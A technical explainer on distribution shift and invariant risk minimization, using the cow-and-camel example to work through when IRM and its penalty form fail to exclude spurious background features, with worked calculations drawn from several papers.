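# Spurious invariant features: why learners built to find invariance can still rely on shortcuts

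## Invariance as a test for shortcuts, and the cow-and-camel example

In machine learning, a classifier is a rule that a program learns from labelled examples and applies to new ones. The usual guarantees for classifiers assume that the new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. When they don't, which is called distribution shift, a classifier that did very well in training can fail badly. One family of methods tries to prevent these failures by comparing several sources of training data and keeping only the features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. These methods can still keep spurious invariant features, which are misleading features whose relation to the label is the same in every training source but changes later.

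A standard example is a classifier that tells cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows in its training pictures stand on green pasture and most of the camels on sand, so the rule "green means cow, beige means camel" gets most of the pictures right. The rule fails on a cow at the beach. The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training, but that relation changes in some other environment. The rule is a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the training data by using spurious features. Nobody could tell from a single pool of such pictures that the shortcut is a mistake. Geirhos and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, make this point with a toy network that had learned to sort objects by their location in the image. Once they controlled for location, its accuracy fell to chance, and they argue that no network could have inferred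 from the training data that shape was the intended cue.

Nothing in ordinary training therefore discourages a classifier from using the background. An environment, which many papers call a "domain", is one source of data with its own distribution, such as photographs from one country. The risk Rₑ(f) of a classifier f in environment e is its expected loss on pictures X and labels Y from that environment. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) chooses the f with the smallest total risk Σₑ Rₑ(f) over the training environments, which is the same as minimizing average loss on the pooled data when the sources are equal in size. ERM will use the background if doing so lowers that total.

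### Where the cows and camels come from

The example entered this literature as a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). In it, cows stand on green pasture in 80% of their pictures from one environment and in 90% of those from a second, in another country. Pooling the pictures preserves the strong link between cows and grass but hides the variation in its strength, which is the evidence against relying on the background. Arjovsky and colleagues add that common practice discards this evidence. For instance, the makers of the MNIST dataset took handwritten digits produced by different writers under different conditions and carefully shuffled them into similar mixes. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) call the two environments Ireland, where most cows have grass behind them, and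 India, where many more cows are on city streets.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) opens with a figure of cow photographs and the labels that ClarifAI, a commercial image-recognition service, gave them. The service missed or mislabelled cows on beaches. The figure contains no camels and is only an illustration, but later papers sometimes describe the cow-and-camel example as a real experiment. For example, *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2021) incorrectly says that Beery and her co-authors trained a neural network to separate camels from cows and that it failed on cows at the beach.

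Their actual experiment used camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal sets them off, so the background at any one location hardly changes. The pictures came from 20 locations in the American Southwest and covered 15 classes. The classifier's error was 19.06% at locations it had seen in training and 41.04% at new ones. This is good evidence that image classifiers lose accuracy in unfamiliar places, but lighting and viewpoint can also change with location, so the gap does not measure the effect of background alone. The dataset is still used to test geographical shift. *WildIng* (2026) pairs it with camera-trap pictures from the Serengeti in its evaluation. The 80% and 90% figures are invented to make the calculation easy.

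### Why causes should be stable

The reason to expect anything to stay the same across environments comes from the study of causation. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, observe that a causal model's predictions generally remain accurate when someone intervenes on the system, while a non-causal model's predictions can be very wrong. They use this to search for causes by collecting all the models whose accuracy stays the same across experimental settings, a set that includes the causal model with high probability.

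A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows the mechanism. Let X₁ be a random quantity with variance σ², let Y be X₁ plus independent noise with the same variance, and let X₂ be Y plus independent noise with variance 1. X₁ is then a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y. Two training environments differ only in σ², which is 10 in one and 20 in the other. A least-squares regression of Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. On X₂ alone, the coefficient is σ²/(σ² + ½), or 0.952 in the first environment and 0.976 in the second. With both variables in the regression, the weights on X₁ and X₂ are 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. ERM puts nearly all its weight on X₂ because X₂ is the better predictor in training. If an intervention then fixes X₂ at one million, ERM's predictions are off by almost that much, while the regression on X₁ alone keeps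 its coefficient and its accuracy. A regression that uses no variables and always predicts the mean is equally stable, so stability is useful only together with predictive power.

This scheme fits photographs less well. Pixels do not cause one another, and Kamath and colleagues note that causal assumptions could at best apply to latent variables behind the image, such as the animal's shape. Even then, the direction of causation is debatable. A human annotator looks at the shape and writes down "cow", which makes the label an effect, but it is just as natural to say that the animal has that shape because it is a cow. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, model the label as generating both the stable and the unstable features, and remark that the stable features could as easily cause the label. They also avoid the word "spurious", because a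 correlation between a label and its own effects is genuine. Most of the literature still uses the word in a weaker sense, which is enough here. The animal's shape is a true invariant feature if its relation to the label holds in all environments, seen and unseen, regardless of which causes the other.

### What a representation can hold constant

Because neural networks do not come with a list of candidate causes to test one by one, methods for images learn a representation Φ(X), the features that the model computes before its final classifier. They require some property of this representation to be the same in every environment. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, sort the methods by which property that is, and find that the requirements often contradict one another. The property may be the distribution of the features,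 P(Φ(X)); the distribution of the features within each class, P(Φ(X) | Y); or the expected label given the features, E[Y | Φ(X)]. If Y is 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, the expected label is the probability that the image shows a cow, given its features.

Equalizing P(Φ(X)) across countries can conflict with accurate classification when the mix of animals differs. Suppose the representation is the animal's shape, which identifies it perfectly, and cows appear in 50% of the pictures from the first country but 90% of those from the second. The distribution of shapes then differs between the countries, so a method that equalizes P(Φ(X)) must discard the best feature. Arjovsky and colleagues warn about this change in proportions. A classifier that is accurate in the first country labels half the pictures there as cows. If it must also label half the pictures in the second country as cows, it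 gets at least 40% of the pictures there wrong.

When the pictures are blurry, one of the other two requirements can hold while the other fails. Suppose 75% of cows and 25% of camels look cow-like in both countries, so that P(Φ(X) | Y) is constant. With equal numbers of each animal, 75% of the cow-like shapes are cows, but with nine cows to every camel, 96% are. The expected label changes even though neither animal's appearance does. The expected label can also stay constant while P(Φ(X) | Y) changes. If 75% of cow-like shapes and 25% of camel-like shapes are cows everywhere, but cow-like shapes make up half of one collection and 80% of the other, then the share of cows that look cow-like rises from 75% to 92%.

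The appropriate requirement depends on how the data arose. For a broad class of shifts, Wang and Veitch prove that if a representation Φ(X) is free of the spurious factors, its distribution within each class is constant when the label causes the features, and the distribution of the label given Φ(X) is constant when the stable features cause the label. The distribution of Φ(X) itself is constant in a third case, where the spurious factors and the label share a hidden cause that varies between environments and the label does not cause the features. They also show that a method based on the expected label can fail if the label causes the features and the class proportions vary, and that rebalancing the classes fixes this. Calculations with cows and camels therefore usually assume equal numbers of both.

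### The IRM objective, and the test on the background

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues propose, works with the expected label. They count a representation as invariant if one and the same classifier on top of it is optimal in every environment. IRM looks for the most accurate predictor of that kind:

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to: w minimizes Rₑ(v∘Φ) over all classifiers v, for every training environment e.

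Here Φ turns the picture into features, w turns the features into a prediction, w∘Φ applies Φ and then w, and v is any other classifier on the same features. The sum is the ERM objective. The new part is the constraint, which requires w to do at least as well in each environment as any v. Kamath and colleagues prove that, for squared loss and for the logistic loss common in classification, this is equivalent to requiring E[Y | Φ(X) = z] to be the same in any two environments for every feature value z that occurs in both. The condition doesn't restrict values that occur in only one of them.

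Now let Φ(X) be the background alone. The thought experiment fixes how often cows stand on grass, but the test depends on how often a picture with grass shows a cow. Suppose each country has 100 cows and 100 camels, and camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass. In the first country, 80 cows and 20 camels are on grass, so P(cow | green) is 0.8. In the second, 90 cows and 10 camels are on grass, so P(cow | green) is 0.9. No single classifier that uses only the background gives the right probability in both countries, so IRM rejects the background.

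Researchers have to test invariance on samples rather than exact probabilities, so they need a statistical test. In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, Bühlmann (2018) formulates invariance as the hypothesis that a set of variables has the same regression coefficients and noise distribution in every environment. Exact tests exist for linear models with Gaussian noise, but if the true relation is far from linear, they typically reject every set of variables, including the right one. More flexible tests can also go wrong. Environments often differ in which inputs they contain, and an imprecise test can reject a set because of that difference even when the relation to the label is the same. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) compares several test designs on the true causes, where every rejection is a false alarm. The best design still has false-alarm rates between 6.0% and 8.7%.

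IRM itself is hard to compute, since every candidate Φ requires solving a separate optimization problem for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint by a penalty:

minimize Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ] over Φ.

Φ now outputs the prediction itself, and w is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it. The derivative shows whether scaling all predictions up or down slightly would reduce the loss in environment e. Because the loss is convex in w, a derivative of zero in every environment means that 1 is the optimal multiplier in all of them. The number λ sets how strongly the formula penalizes nonzero derivatives, and at λ = 0 the formula is ERM.

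Let +1 stand for a cow or a green background and −1 for a camel or a sandy background. Suppose the loss is half the squared error and the model predicts c times the background. The derivative in each environment is then c(c − m), where m is the average product of background and label, 0.6 in the first country and 0.8 in the second. ERM gives c = 0.7, where the derivatives are +0.07 and −0.07, so weaker predictions would reduce the loss in the first country but increase it in the second. Both derivatives are zero only at c = 0, where the model ignores the background. However, the squared derivatives at c = 0.7 add up to only 0.0098, compared with a total loss of 0.51, so the penalty has little effect when λ = 1.

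Kamath and colleagues analyse a problem with these same frequencies and a second feature, which in the example would be a blurry shape that matches the label 75% of the time in every environment. ERM uses both features, but its predictions always follow the background. In a new environment where the background matches the label only 10% of the time, ERM is wrong 90% of the time and its loss is 0.985, worse than the 0.5 from always predicting zero. IRM uses only the shape, and its loss is 0.375 in both the old and new environments. In this problem, imposing IRMv1's measure of invariance as a strict constraint gives the same predictor as IRM.

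### Two meanings of "spurious invariant"

IRM discarded the background in that example because the background's correlation with the label varied across the training environments. *Conditional Entropy Minimization Principle for Learning Domain Invariant Representation Features* (Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) defines spurious invariant features as features that are "invariant across all seen domains, but change in the unseen domain". Papers use the term for two different situations.

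In one of them, the feature looks stable by itself. This happens trivially if cows stand on grass 80% of the time in both countries and camels stand on sand equally often. It can also happen when cows are on grass 80% of the time in one country and 90% in the other, if the numbers of animals also differ. Suppose the first country still has 80 cows and 20 camels on grass, and 20 cows and 80 camels on sand, while the second has 144 cows and 36 camels on grass, and 16 cows and 64 camels on sand. The second country's cows are on grass 90% of the time, yet P(cow | green) is 0.8 and P(cow | sand) is 0.2 in both countries. The background therefore passes the test, and only a further environment, such as one with cows on beaches, would reveal the shortcut. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove for a linear model that IRM keeps using unstable features until the number of training environments exceeds the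 number of dimensions in which those features vary.

In the other situation, the background fails the invariance test alone but passes when combined with shape. This happens when shape determines the label. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) gives cows and camels as an example of this case. A cow-shaped animal is a cow on both grass and sand, so a representation that contains both shape and background satisfies the invariance condition, which therefore does not exclude the background. Nguyen and colleagues model learned features with this kind of mixture as a weighted sum of a true invariant part and a spurious part.

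Their experiments use the term even more loosely. One of their datasets is the coloured version of MNIST from Arjovsky and colleagues, with digits in red or green, and they describe its colour as a spurious invariant feature by design. But the colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, so colour alone fails the invariance test, as the background did. It also fails when combined with the digit's shape. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape doesn't determine the label, and the probability of the label given shape and colour together still differs between the two environments. An exact invariance test would therefore reject the colour, so if a trained model uses it anyway, the fault lies with the practical method or its training, not with the invariance condition.

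## Too few environments to expose the background

The invariance condition itself fails to exclude the background when the background's relation to the label does not vary during training. Suppose that in both countries 90% of cows stand on grass, 90% of camels stand on sand, and there are equal numbers of each animal. P(cow | green) is then 0.9 in both, so the background passes the test. If the animals also look the same in both countries, the two distributions are identical and every other representation passes too. IRM's constraint then excludes nothing, so IRM has the same solution as ERM, which fails when the background's relation to the label changes.

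A very small difference between the countries helps little in practice. If the background matches the label 90% of the time in one country and 89% in the other, an exact test for invariance rejects the background. But in the one-feature calculation for IRMv1, the ERM solution is now c = 0.79, and its squared derivatives add up to about 0.0001. Even with λ = 100, the penalty adds only about 0.01 to a total loss of 0.38. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) shows more generally that when the training environments are very similar and a spurious representation gives a low training loss, the derivatives can be small enough for IRMv1 to accept it. Experimenters can avoid this problem by design. For example, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which tests IRM on text classification, uses training environments that deliberately differ in the strength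 of the spurious correlations. People who collect photographs usually have to accept whatever variation their sources contain.

### Stable combinations of unstable features

Even if every property of the background varies a lot, some combination of those properties may not. Rosenfeld and colleagues study this with a model in which the label y is +1 (a cow) with probability η and −1 (a camel) otherwise. Two groups of features depend on the label:

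z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c² I) and z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e² I).

Here N(m, σ² I) is a Gaussian with mean m and independent coordinates of variance σ². The d_c invariant features z_c, such as measurements of the animal's shape, have the same μ_c and σ_c in every environment. The d_e environmental features z_e, such as measurements of the background, have a mean μ_e and variance σ_e² that depend on the environment e. The learner receives only the picture x = f(z_c, z_e), where f loses no information and, for the results below, is linear. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited pictures from each training environment, so any failure comes from the objective, not sampling error.

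IRM is supposed to find the best predictor that uses only z_c, called the optimal invariant predictor. Its log-odds for "cow" are (2μ_c/σ_c²)·z_c + log(η/(1 − η)) in every environment. With equal numbers of cows and camels, its accuracy is the probability that a standard normal variable is below ‖μ_c‖/σ_c.

Now suppose the background has two measured properties, the greenness of the ground and the greyness of the sky, both with variance 1. In the first country μ_e = (1, 0), so cow pictures have greener ground than camel pictures but similar skies. In the second country μ_e = (0, 1), so cow pictures have greyer skies but similar ground. Neither property passes the test alone, because the best coefficient on greenness is 2 in the first country and 0 in the second, and the reverse is true for greyness.

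However, the learner can also use the projection t = p·z_e with p = (1, 1)/√2, which is the sum of the two properties divided by √2. Its mean is y/√2 = 0.707y in both countries and its variance is 1, so the log-odds of a cow given t are

½(t + 0.707)² − ½(t − 0.707)² = 1.414t

in both. The same classifier is therefore optimal in the two countries. It answers "cow" when t is positive, and it is right about 76% of the time. In a new country where the cows are on sunny beaches and the camels are in a green and rainy zoo, the mean might be (−1, −1). The mean of t is then −1.414y, and the same classifier is right about 8% of the time.

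IRM will use this projection rather than ignore the background. Suppose shape alone gives 75% accuracy, so that ‖μ_c‖/σ_c is 0.674. Shape and t together give 84% in both training countries and satisfy the constraint, but accuracy falls to 29% in the new country. ERM with a linear classifier finds exactly the same predictor. Swapping the two background properties only swaps the two countries, so ERM gives both properties the same weight, and the background affects its predictions only through t.

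### One environment for each dimension, and at least one more

In their Theorem 5.1, Rosenfeld and colleagues generalize this to any number of training environments, E. If E ≤ d_e and the environmental means are linearly independent, some linear representation satisfies IRM's constraint while keeping d_e + 1 − E dimensions of environmental features. The resulting predictor has strictly lower expected loss and error rate than the optimal invariant predictor. Because IRM minimizes the loss, its optimum must then use the environmental features. If E > d_e and the environments meet certain non-degeneracy conditions, every linear representation that satisfies the constraint and has a non-zero classifier ignores the environmental features completely. IRM's solution is then the optimal invariant predictor.

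The proof for E ≤ d_e generalizes the projection t. A unit vector p gives a stable projection if p·μ_e = σ_e²·μ̃ in every training environment, for some fixed number μ̃, because the best coefficient on p·z_e is then 2μ̃ in all of them. Each environment adds one equation, and p has d_e coordinates that can be chosen to satisfy them. For example, with 100 measured background properties and 10 countries, 91 dimensions of background information remain. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more environmental dimensions than training environments.

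The background information that survives can predict better than the shape. Their Theorem 5.3 shows that when E ≤ d_e, a predictor can use only environmental features and still satisfy IRM's constraint. This predictor makes fewer errors than the optimal invariant predictor in every training environment where σ_e·μ̃ > ‖μ_c‖/σ_c, given a mild condition on class balance. In the two-country example, this inequality is 0.707 > 0.674, and the background gives 76% accuracy compared with 75% for the shape. In toy calculations with various dimensions and variances, the inequality held until the number of environments was on the order of d_e − d_c.

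A third training country can remove the projection t from the example. With unit variances, the best coefficient on p·z_e is 2p·μ_e, so a stable direction p must be perpendicular to every difference between the means. The first two means, (1, 0) and (0, 1), leave only the direction (1, 1). If the third country has mean (1, 1), the best coefficient on t is 2.83 there and 1.41 in the others, so no stable direction remains. Combining t with shape does not change this. When the variances are equal, the third mean must lie off the line through the first two. A mean of (2, −1) is farther away but lies on that line, so it would not help, because the projection would still have mean 0.707y.

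If the variances differ, d_e + 1 environments can be too few. The theorem's non-degeneracy conditions include one on the variances, and simple algebra shows that it cannot hold with exactly d_e + 1 environments whose means are in general position. Suppose greenness is the only background property, with mean y and variance 1 in one country, and mean 2y and variance 3 in another. Shape has mean y and variance 1 in both. The single feature 2.414 × shape + greenness has a best coefficient of exactly 1 in both countries. Its accuracy is 90% in the first and 93% in the second, compared with 84% for shape alone, so IRM keeps the greenness even though there are two environments and only one environmental dimension. One more environment satisfies the condition, except for coincidental values of the means and variances.

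Arjovsky and colleagues had earlier given a larger number of environments that would suffice. As Rosenfeld and colleagues describe it, about d − r + d/r environments are enough for a representation of rank r on pictures with d dimensions. With three invariant and six environmental dimensions, d = 9 and r = 3, so the formula gives nine environments instead of seven. Because the formula depends on d, it gives more than 10,000 environments for pictures with 10,000 pixels, even if only a few features vary. It also doesn't show what happens with fewer environments.

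Rosenfeld and colleagues checked their count on synthetic data with those dimensions. A predictor could reach 71.9% accuracy with the invariant features and 99.8% with the environmental features. They tested the trained predictors in new environments with the sign of the environmental means reversed. With six or fewer training environments, IRM mostly did as badly as ERM, but with more than six it performed much more like the optimal invariant predictor. In some runs it found the invariant solution with only six, perhaps because the competing solution is then a single point that the optimizer can miss. Training was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution, so they had to search for values of λ and the learning rate that worked in all five runs.

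This count of required environments applies to IRM with linear features. Under other assumptions, algorithms that match feature distributions need a number of environments that grows only logarithmically with d_e. For non-linear f, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the number of dimensions no longer reliably indicates how many environments are enough.

### When invariance in training extends to other environments

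Kamath and colleagues do not assume Gaussian features. They consider a family of environments indexed by a parameter θ and ask when a predictor that is invariant on the training environments is invariant on the whole family. Invariance in training cannot guarantee this unless the environments are linked in some way, because the family could otherwise include an environment unrelated to the training ones.

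Their Proposition 7 shows that it is not enough for the distribution of pictures and labels to change continuously with θ. They construct a continuous family, with θ between 0 and 1, in which training on every environment with θ below ¼ still fails to identify the predictors that are invariant on the whole family. In a version with cows, the background could match the label 90% of the time for every θ up to ¼, and then the match rate could fall steadily to 10% as θ approaches 1. Even infinitely many training environments from the first quarter would contain no sign of the fall.

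Proposition 8 replaces continuity with the stronger assumption that the family is analytic, meaning that each probability is given by a convergent power series in θ around every value of θ. This rules out a background that is stable over one interval of θ but changes elsewhere, because a non-constant analytic function cannot be constant on an interval. If θ ranges over a connected open set and there are finitely many possible pictures and labels, then for almost any two training environments, the predictors that IRM counts as invariant on those two are the same as those invariant on the whole family.

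The proof relies on there being finitely many representations to check. A representation matters only through which pictures it groups together, and finitely many pictures can be grouped in only finitely many ways. If the expected label for some group varies anywhere in the family, analyticity implies that two randomly chosen environments almost never give it the same value. Because there are finitely many groupings, this holds for all the unstable ones at once. Coincidences are still possible. If the background matches the label with probability 0.9 − θ(1 − θ), for example, the environments θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.8 both give 0.74, so the background passes as invariant.

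The two-environment result is consistent with Rosenfeld and colleagues' requirement of at least d_e + 1 environments because the settings differ. Their Gaussian family is also analytic in its means and variances, but its features take infinitely many values, so the learner can choose among infinitely many projections. For any two linearly independent means, some projection is stable. Kamath and colleagues' version of Proposition 8 for infinitely many inputs requires a continuum of training environments with positive volume. They require the same for the scalar constraint behind IRMv1, even with finitely many pictures. The number of possible digital photographs is finite, but the two-environment result also assumes exact probabilities for every group of pictures, which no realistic sample provides.

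### How different the environments are, and how many pictures they contain

Sampling error makes exact invariance useless as a criterion. Kamath and colleagues describe three environments in which the shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time in each, while the background disagrees 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. With these exact numbers, IRM finds the predictor based on shape. They then change the shape's rates slightly, as a finite sample would, to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%. The strict scalar version of IRM now returns a predictor that always outputs zero. A usable method therefore has to tolerate small differences between environments, but it can then also accept a background whose rate of disagreement with the label varies only slightly.

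How many pictures are needed thus depends on how much the background varies. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study this in a Gaussian model with d dimensions, of which k are invariant. The label is a number here, equal to a linear function of the invariant features plus noise. The spurious features are the label times a vector μ_e, plus noise, and only μ_e differs between environments. If μ_e is the same everywhere, no amount of data identifies the invariant features. Otherwise, what matters is the matrix

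M = Σ (μ_e − μ_e′)(μ_e − μ_e′)ᵀ, summed over all pairs of environments.

Apart from exceptional coincidences, the invariant features are identifiable if M has full rank d − k. This requires at least d − k + 1 environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions. The rank condition is sufficient, but fewer environments may be enough if the spurious features vary in a more restricted way.

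The smallest eigenvalue of M measures how well the environments expose the direction they expose least. For the means (1, 0) and (0, 1), the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction (1, 1), the projection on which IRM went wrong. Adding an environment with mean (1, 1) changes the eigenvalues to 3 and 1. Adding one with mean (2, −1) instead changes them to 12 and 0, so the environments differ far more overall but still do not expose the projection.

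Zhou and colleagues show that if no direction is neglected in this way, the number of samples needed from each environment is proportional to k(d − k)/(E·γ²), where E is the number of environments and γ measures how much the spurious features differ between them. With far fewer samples, every method has a substantial error in the worst case. Halving γ quadruples the number of samples needed, while doubling the number of environments halves it, so a few very different countries can be more useful than many similar ones.

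In their synthetic experiments, a method had to pick out the invariant features from a list, by default 4 out of 20, using data from four environments. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correct picks from 20%, the same as guessing, to 100%. Four environments are far fewer than the 17 the rank condition requires, but the method only had to choose among 20 given features, not among all their combinations, which makes the task much easier.

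Their results on coloured MNIST are weaker evidence about invariance. When the colour was equally reliable in all training environments, accuracy on the worst group of test images was 54% for ERM and 61% for IRM. When its reliability varied strongly, accuracy rose to 76% for ERM and 84% for IRM. ERM does not compare environments, yet it gained 22 points to IRM's 23, so nearly all of the improvement was possible without that comparison. The comparison also cannot explain IRM's seven-point lead in the first setting, because the colour was equally reliable in every environment.

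Zhou and colleagues also argue that finding the invariant features may be impractical even with enough data to identify them. They construct problems with as few as two environments in which an exhaustive search finds these features from a moderate number of samples, but no fast algorithm can, assuming that a certain problem of finding a sparse signal in noise is computationally hard. They motivate this assumption with related hardness conjectures but do not derive it from them.

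*How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) gives a simpler rule for the number of samples. Each of E environments must supply at least a/E + b samples, where a and b depend on the desired accuracy and the flexibility of the classifier. With one set of illustrative values this is 921/E + 50, so more environments reduce the requirement but never below 50 samples each. Zheng reports no experiments, and the proof contains an error. One step assumes that a single classifier fitted to the pooled data has, on average, a training loss no higher than that of separate classifiers fitted to each environment, when in fact it is no lower. Suppose that classifiers use only the background, which matches the label 90% of the time in half of the countries and 10% in the other half. Separate classifiers are right 90% of the time, while a single one is right 50% of the time, however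 many countries and pictures it is trained on. The rule is therefore unproven when the best classifier differs between environments.

Zheng's bound on the error in new environments also contains a term for the distance between the training and test distributions, and more training data does not shrink it. *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026), which considers training on few samples with a penalty on the size of the classifier's weights, has the same kind of term. In the cows and camels example, if the background matches the label 90% of the time in training and 10% in the country with cows on beaches, and those are the only features, the term is about 1.7. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information about that country.

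### Guarantees for most environments instead of all

One way to avoid such a term is to assume that the new environments come from the same population as the training environments. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) suppose that a learner samples environments at random and must find a classifier whose error is at most τ in all but a small share of the population. They assume that some available classifier has an error slightly below τ in every environment, but they assume nothing about how the environments are related. Their learner picks the classifier with the smallest worst-case error across the sampled environments.

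The worst-case rule can work where ERM fails. Suppose a classifier based on shape is wrong 25% of the time everywhere, and one based on the background is wrong 10% of the time in nine countries out of ten and 90% of the time in the tenth. The background classifier's average error is 18%, so ERM will choose it even with data from every country. The worst-case rule switches to shape as soon as the sample includes one country where the background classifier is wrong 90% of the time. The chance of that is 65% with 10 countries and 96% with 30.

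When a learner can choose among many classifiers, the number of environments it needs depends on what Dwork and colleagues call the domain shattering dimension. This dimension, D, is the size of the largest set of environments where, for every subset, some classifier has an error below τ − α on the subset and above τ on the rest, with α a chosen margin. If D is large, good performance in the environments seen so far is weak evidence of good performance in the others. To keep the share of bad environments below s, the learner needs about D/s environments, up to logarithmic factors. A lower bound shows that this number cannot be reduced much, although the bound applies to a slightly stricter error threshold and sometimes requires adding a few environments to the family.

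Dwork and colleagues also prove that D is at most of order v·log(1/α), where v is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. Any class that is learnable from a single distribution in the usual sense is therefore also learnable in this sense from a finite number of environments. But D is generally hard to compute, so someone collecting photographs cannot readily use the result to work out how many countries to visit.

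The guarantee is also weaker than the one IRM is meant to provide, since it allows failure in rare environments. If only one country in a thousand has its cows on beaches, a sample of 30 countries will miss all such countries 97% of the time. The learner will then rely on the background, and the guarantee will still hold, because the background fails in only 0.1% of countries.

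## When shape settles the label, invariance does not exclude the background

When training environments are too few or too similar, more varied data can expose the background as unstable. This remedy stops working when the animal's shape settles the label, because shape and background together then pass the invariance test. The background adds nothing to the shape, so

P(cow | shape, background) = P(cow | shape)

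in every country. The background may match the animal 90% of the time in one country, 50% in a second and 10% in a third, but these frequencies do not appear in the equation, and neither would that of a thousandth country. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* argues that many common classification tasks have this structure, and that IRM fails on them for this reason.

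### Fully and partially informative features

The argument depends on whether the true invariant features leave anything for other features to explain. Let Φ* be the map that extracts the true invariant features from the picture. These features are fully informative if, in every environment, the label is independent of the rest of the picture given those features:

Y ⊥ X | Φ*(X).

Invariant features such as shape are partially informative if, in at least one environment, the label still depends on the background once the shape is known. In that environment, the background improves the prediction even for a learner that already uses the shape.

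Fully informative features need not determine the label. Suppose an annotator recognizes every animal but writes the wrong name 25% of the time, whatever the background. A cow-shaped animal then has the label "cow" with probability 0.75 on grass and on sand, in every country. Shape predicts the label imperfectly, but adding the background does not improve the prediction.

Now suppose the labels are correct and the shapes are the blurry ones from the earlier comparison of ERM and IRM. The shape matches the label 75% of the time, and the background matches it 80% of the time in one country and 90% in the other. If their errors are independent, a cow-like shape on grass is a cow with probability 0.92 in the first country and 0.96 in the second. On sand, the probabilities are 0.43 and 0.25. The background helps correct the shape's errors, but by a different amount in each country, so shape and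 background together fail the invariance test. The shape alone is right 75% of the time in both stories. The stories differ in whether the background has a link to the label that does not pass through the shape.

Causal graphs show the same difference. In the fully informative model, the shape causes the label, and the background may be correlated with the shape but has no separate link to the label. In the models of Arjovsky and colleagues and of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the label itself causes the spurious feature, so the label and background remain linked even when the shape is fixed. Ahuja and colleagues add a graph with a confounder, a hidden common cause of the background and the errors in the label. For example, a rainy season might make the ground greener and the light worse, so annotators make more mistakes on pictures with grass.

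### Two bits and a threshold

The smallest example of the fully informative case has one bit for the shape and one for the background. Let x_inv be 1 for a cow's shape and 0 for a camel's, and let x_spu be 1 for grass and 0 for sand. The label always equals x_inv, and both animals are equally common. The background equals x_inv with probability pₑ, which is above ½ in every training environment. A linear classifier answers "cow" when

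w_inv·x_inv + w_spu·x_spu ≥ ½(w_inv + w_spu).

Moving everything to the left gives w_inv(x_inv − ½) + w_spu(x_spu − ½) ≥ 0. The shape moves this score up or down by half of w_inv, and the background moves it by half of |w_spu|. Whenever w_inv > |w_spu|, the shape determines the prediction and the classifier makes no errors, for any value of pₑ. Under 0–1 loss, which counts errors, no classifier can do better in any environment, so every classifier with w_inv > |w_spu| minimizes ERM's objective and satisfies IRM's constraint. Only those with w_spu = 0 are safe when the background can take any value.

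Suppose w_inv = 1 and w_spu = 0.8, so the threshold is 0.9. Suppose also that the background feature measures greenness and can take values beyond the two familiar ones, such as −1 for red rock or 2 for unusually bright grass.

| Picture | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass (1) | 1.8 | cow |
| Cow on sand (0) | 1.0 | cow |
| Camel on grass (1) | 0.8 | camel |
| Camel on sand (0) | 0 | camel |
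| Cow on red rock (−1) | 0.2 | camel (wrong) |
| Camel on bright grass (2) | 1.6 | cow (wrong) |

This classifier gives the background almost as much weight as the shape, yet it labels every cow on sand correctly. It makes mistakes only on new backgrounds that are far enough from the familiar ones. It mislabels a cow when the background value falls below −0.125. With w_spu = 0.1, that threshold would be −4.5.

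More environments do help if they contain new backgrounds instead of new frequencies. If the training pictures include cows on red rock, a classifier without errors needs w_inv ≥ 3w_spu, which rules out a background weight of 0.8 but still allows 0.3. However, these pictures help ERM as much as IRM, because the classifiers they rule out now make training errors.

### When a cow on sand really is misread

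In the two-bit example, a classifier with the lowest possible training error reads cows on sand correctly, even if it relies on the background, because training included such cows. If pₑ is 0.9, a tenth of the cows stand on sand, and misreading them would raise the training error. Reliance on the background is usually said to make a classifier misread any cow on sand, but here something else has to go wrong to produce that failure.

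Training may contain no cows on sand. The two bits are then always equal, and any weights with a positive sum fit the data perfectly. With w_inv = 0.2 and w_spu = 1, a cow on sand scores 0.2, which is below the threshold of 0.6, so the classifier labels it a camel. The background alone also passes the invariance test in this case, because P(cow | green) is 1 in every training environment.

The other possibility is that training stops before the classifier has learned to give the shape enough weight. With w_inv = 0.5 and w_spu = 0.8, the threshold is 0.65, and a cow on sand scores only 0.5. This classifier misclassifies every cow on sand in the training data too. With pₑ = 0.9 it still gets 90% of the training pictures right, so a short training run can easily end with these weights.

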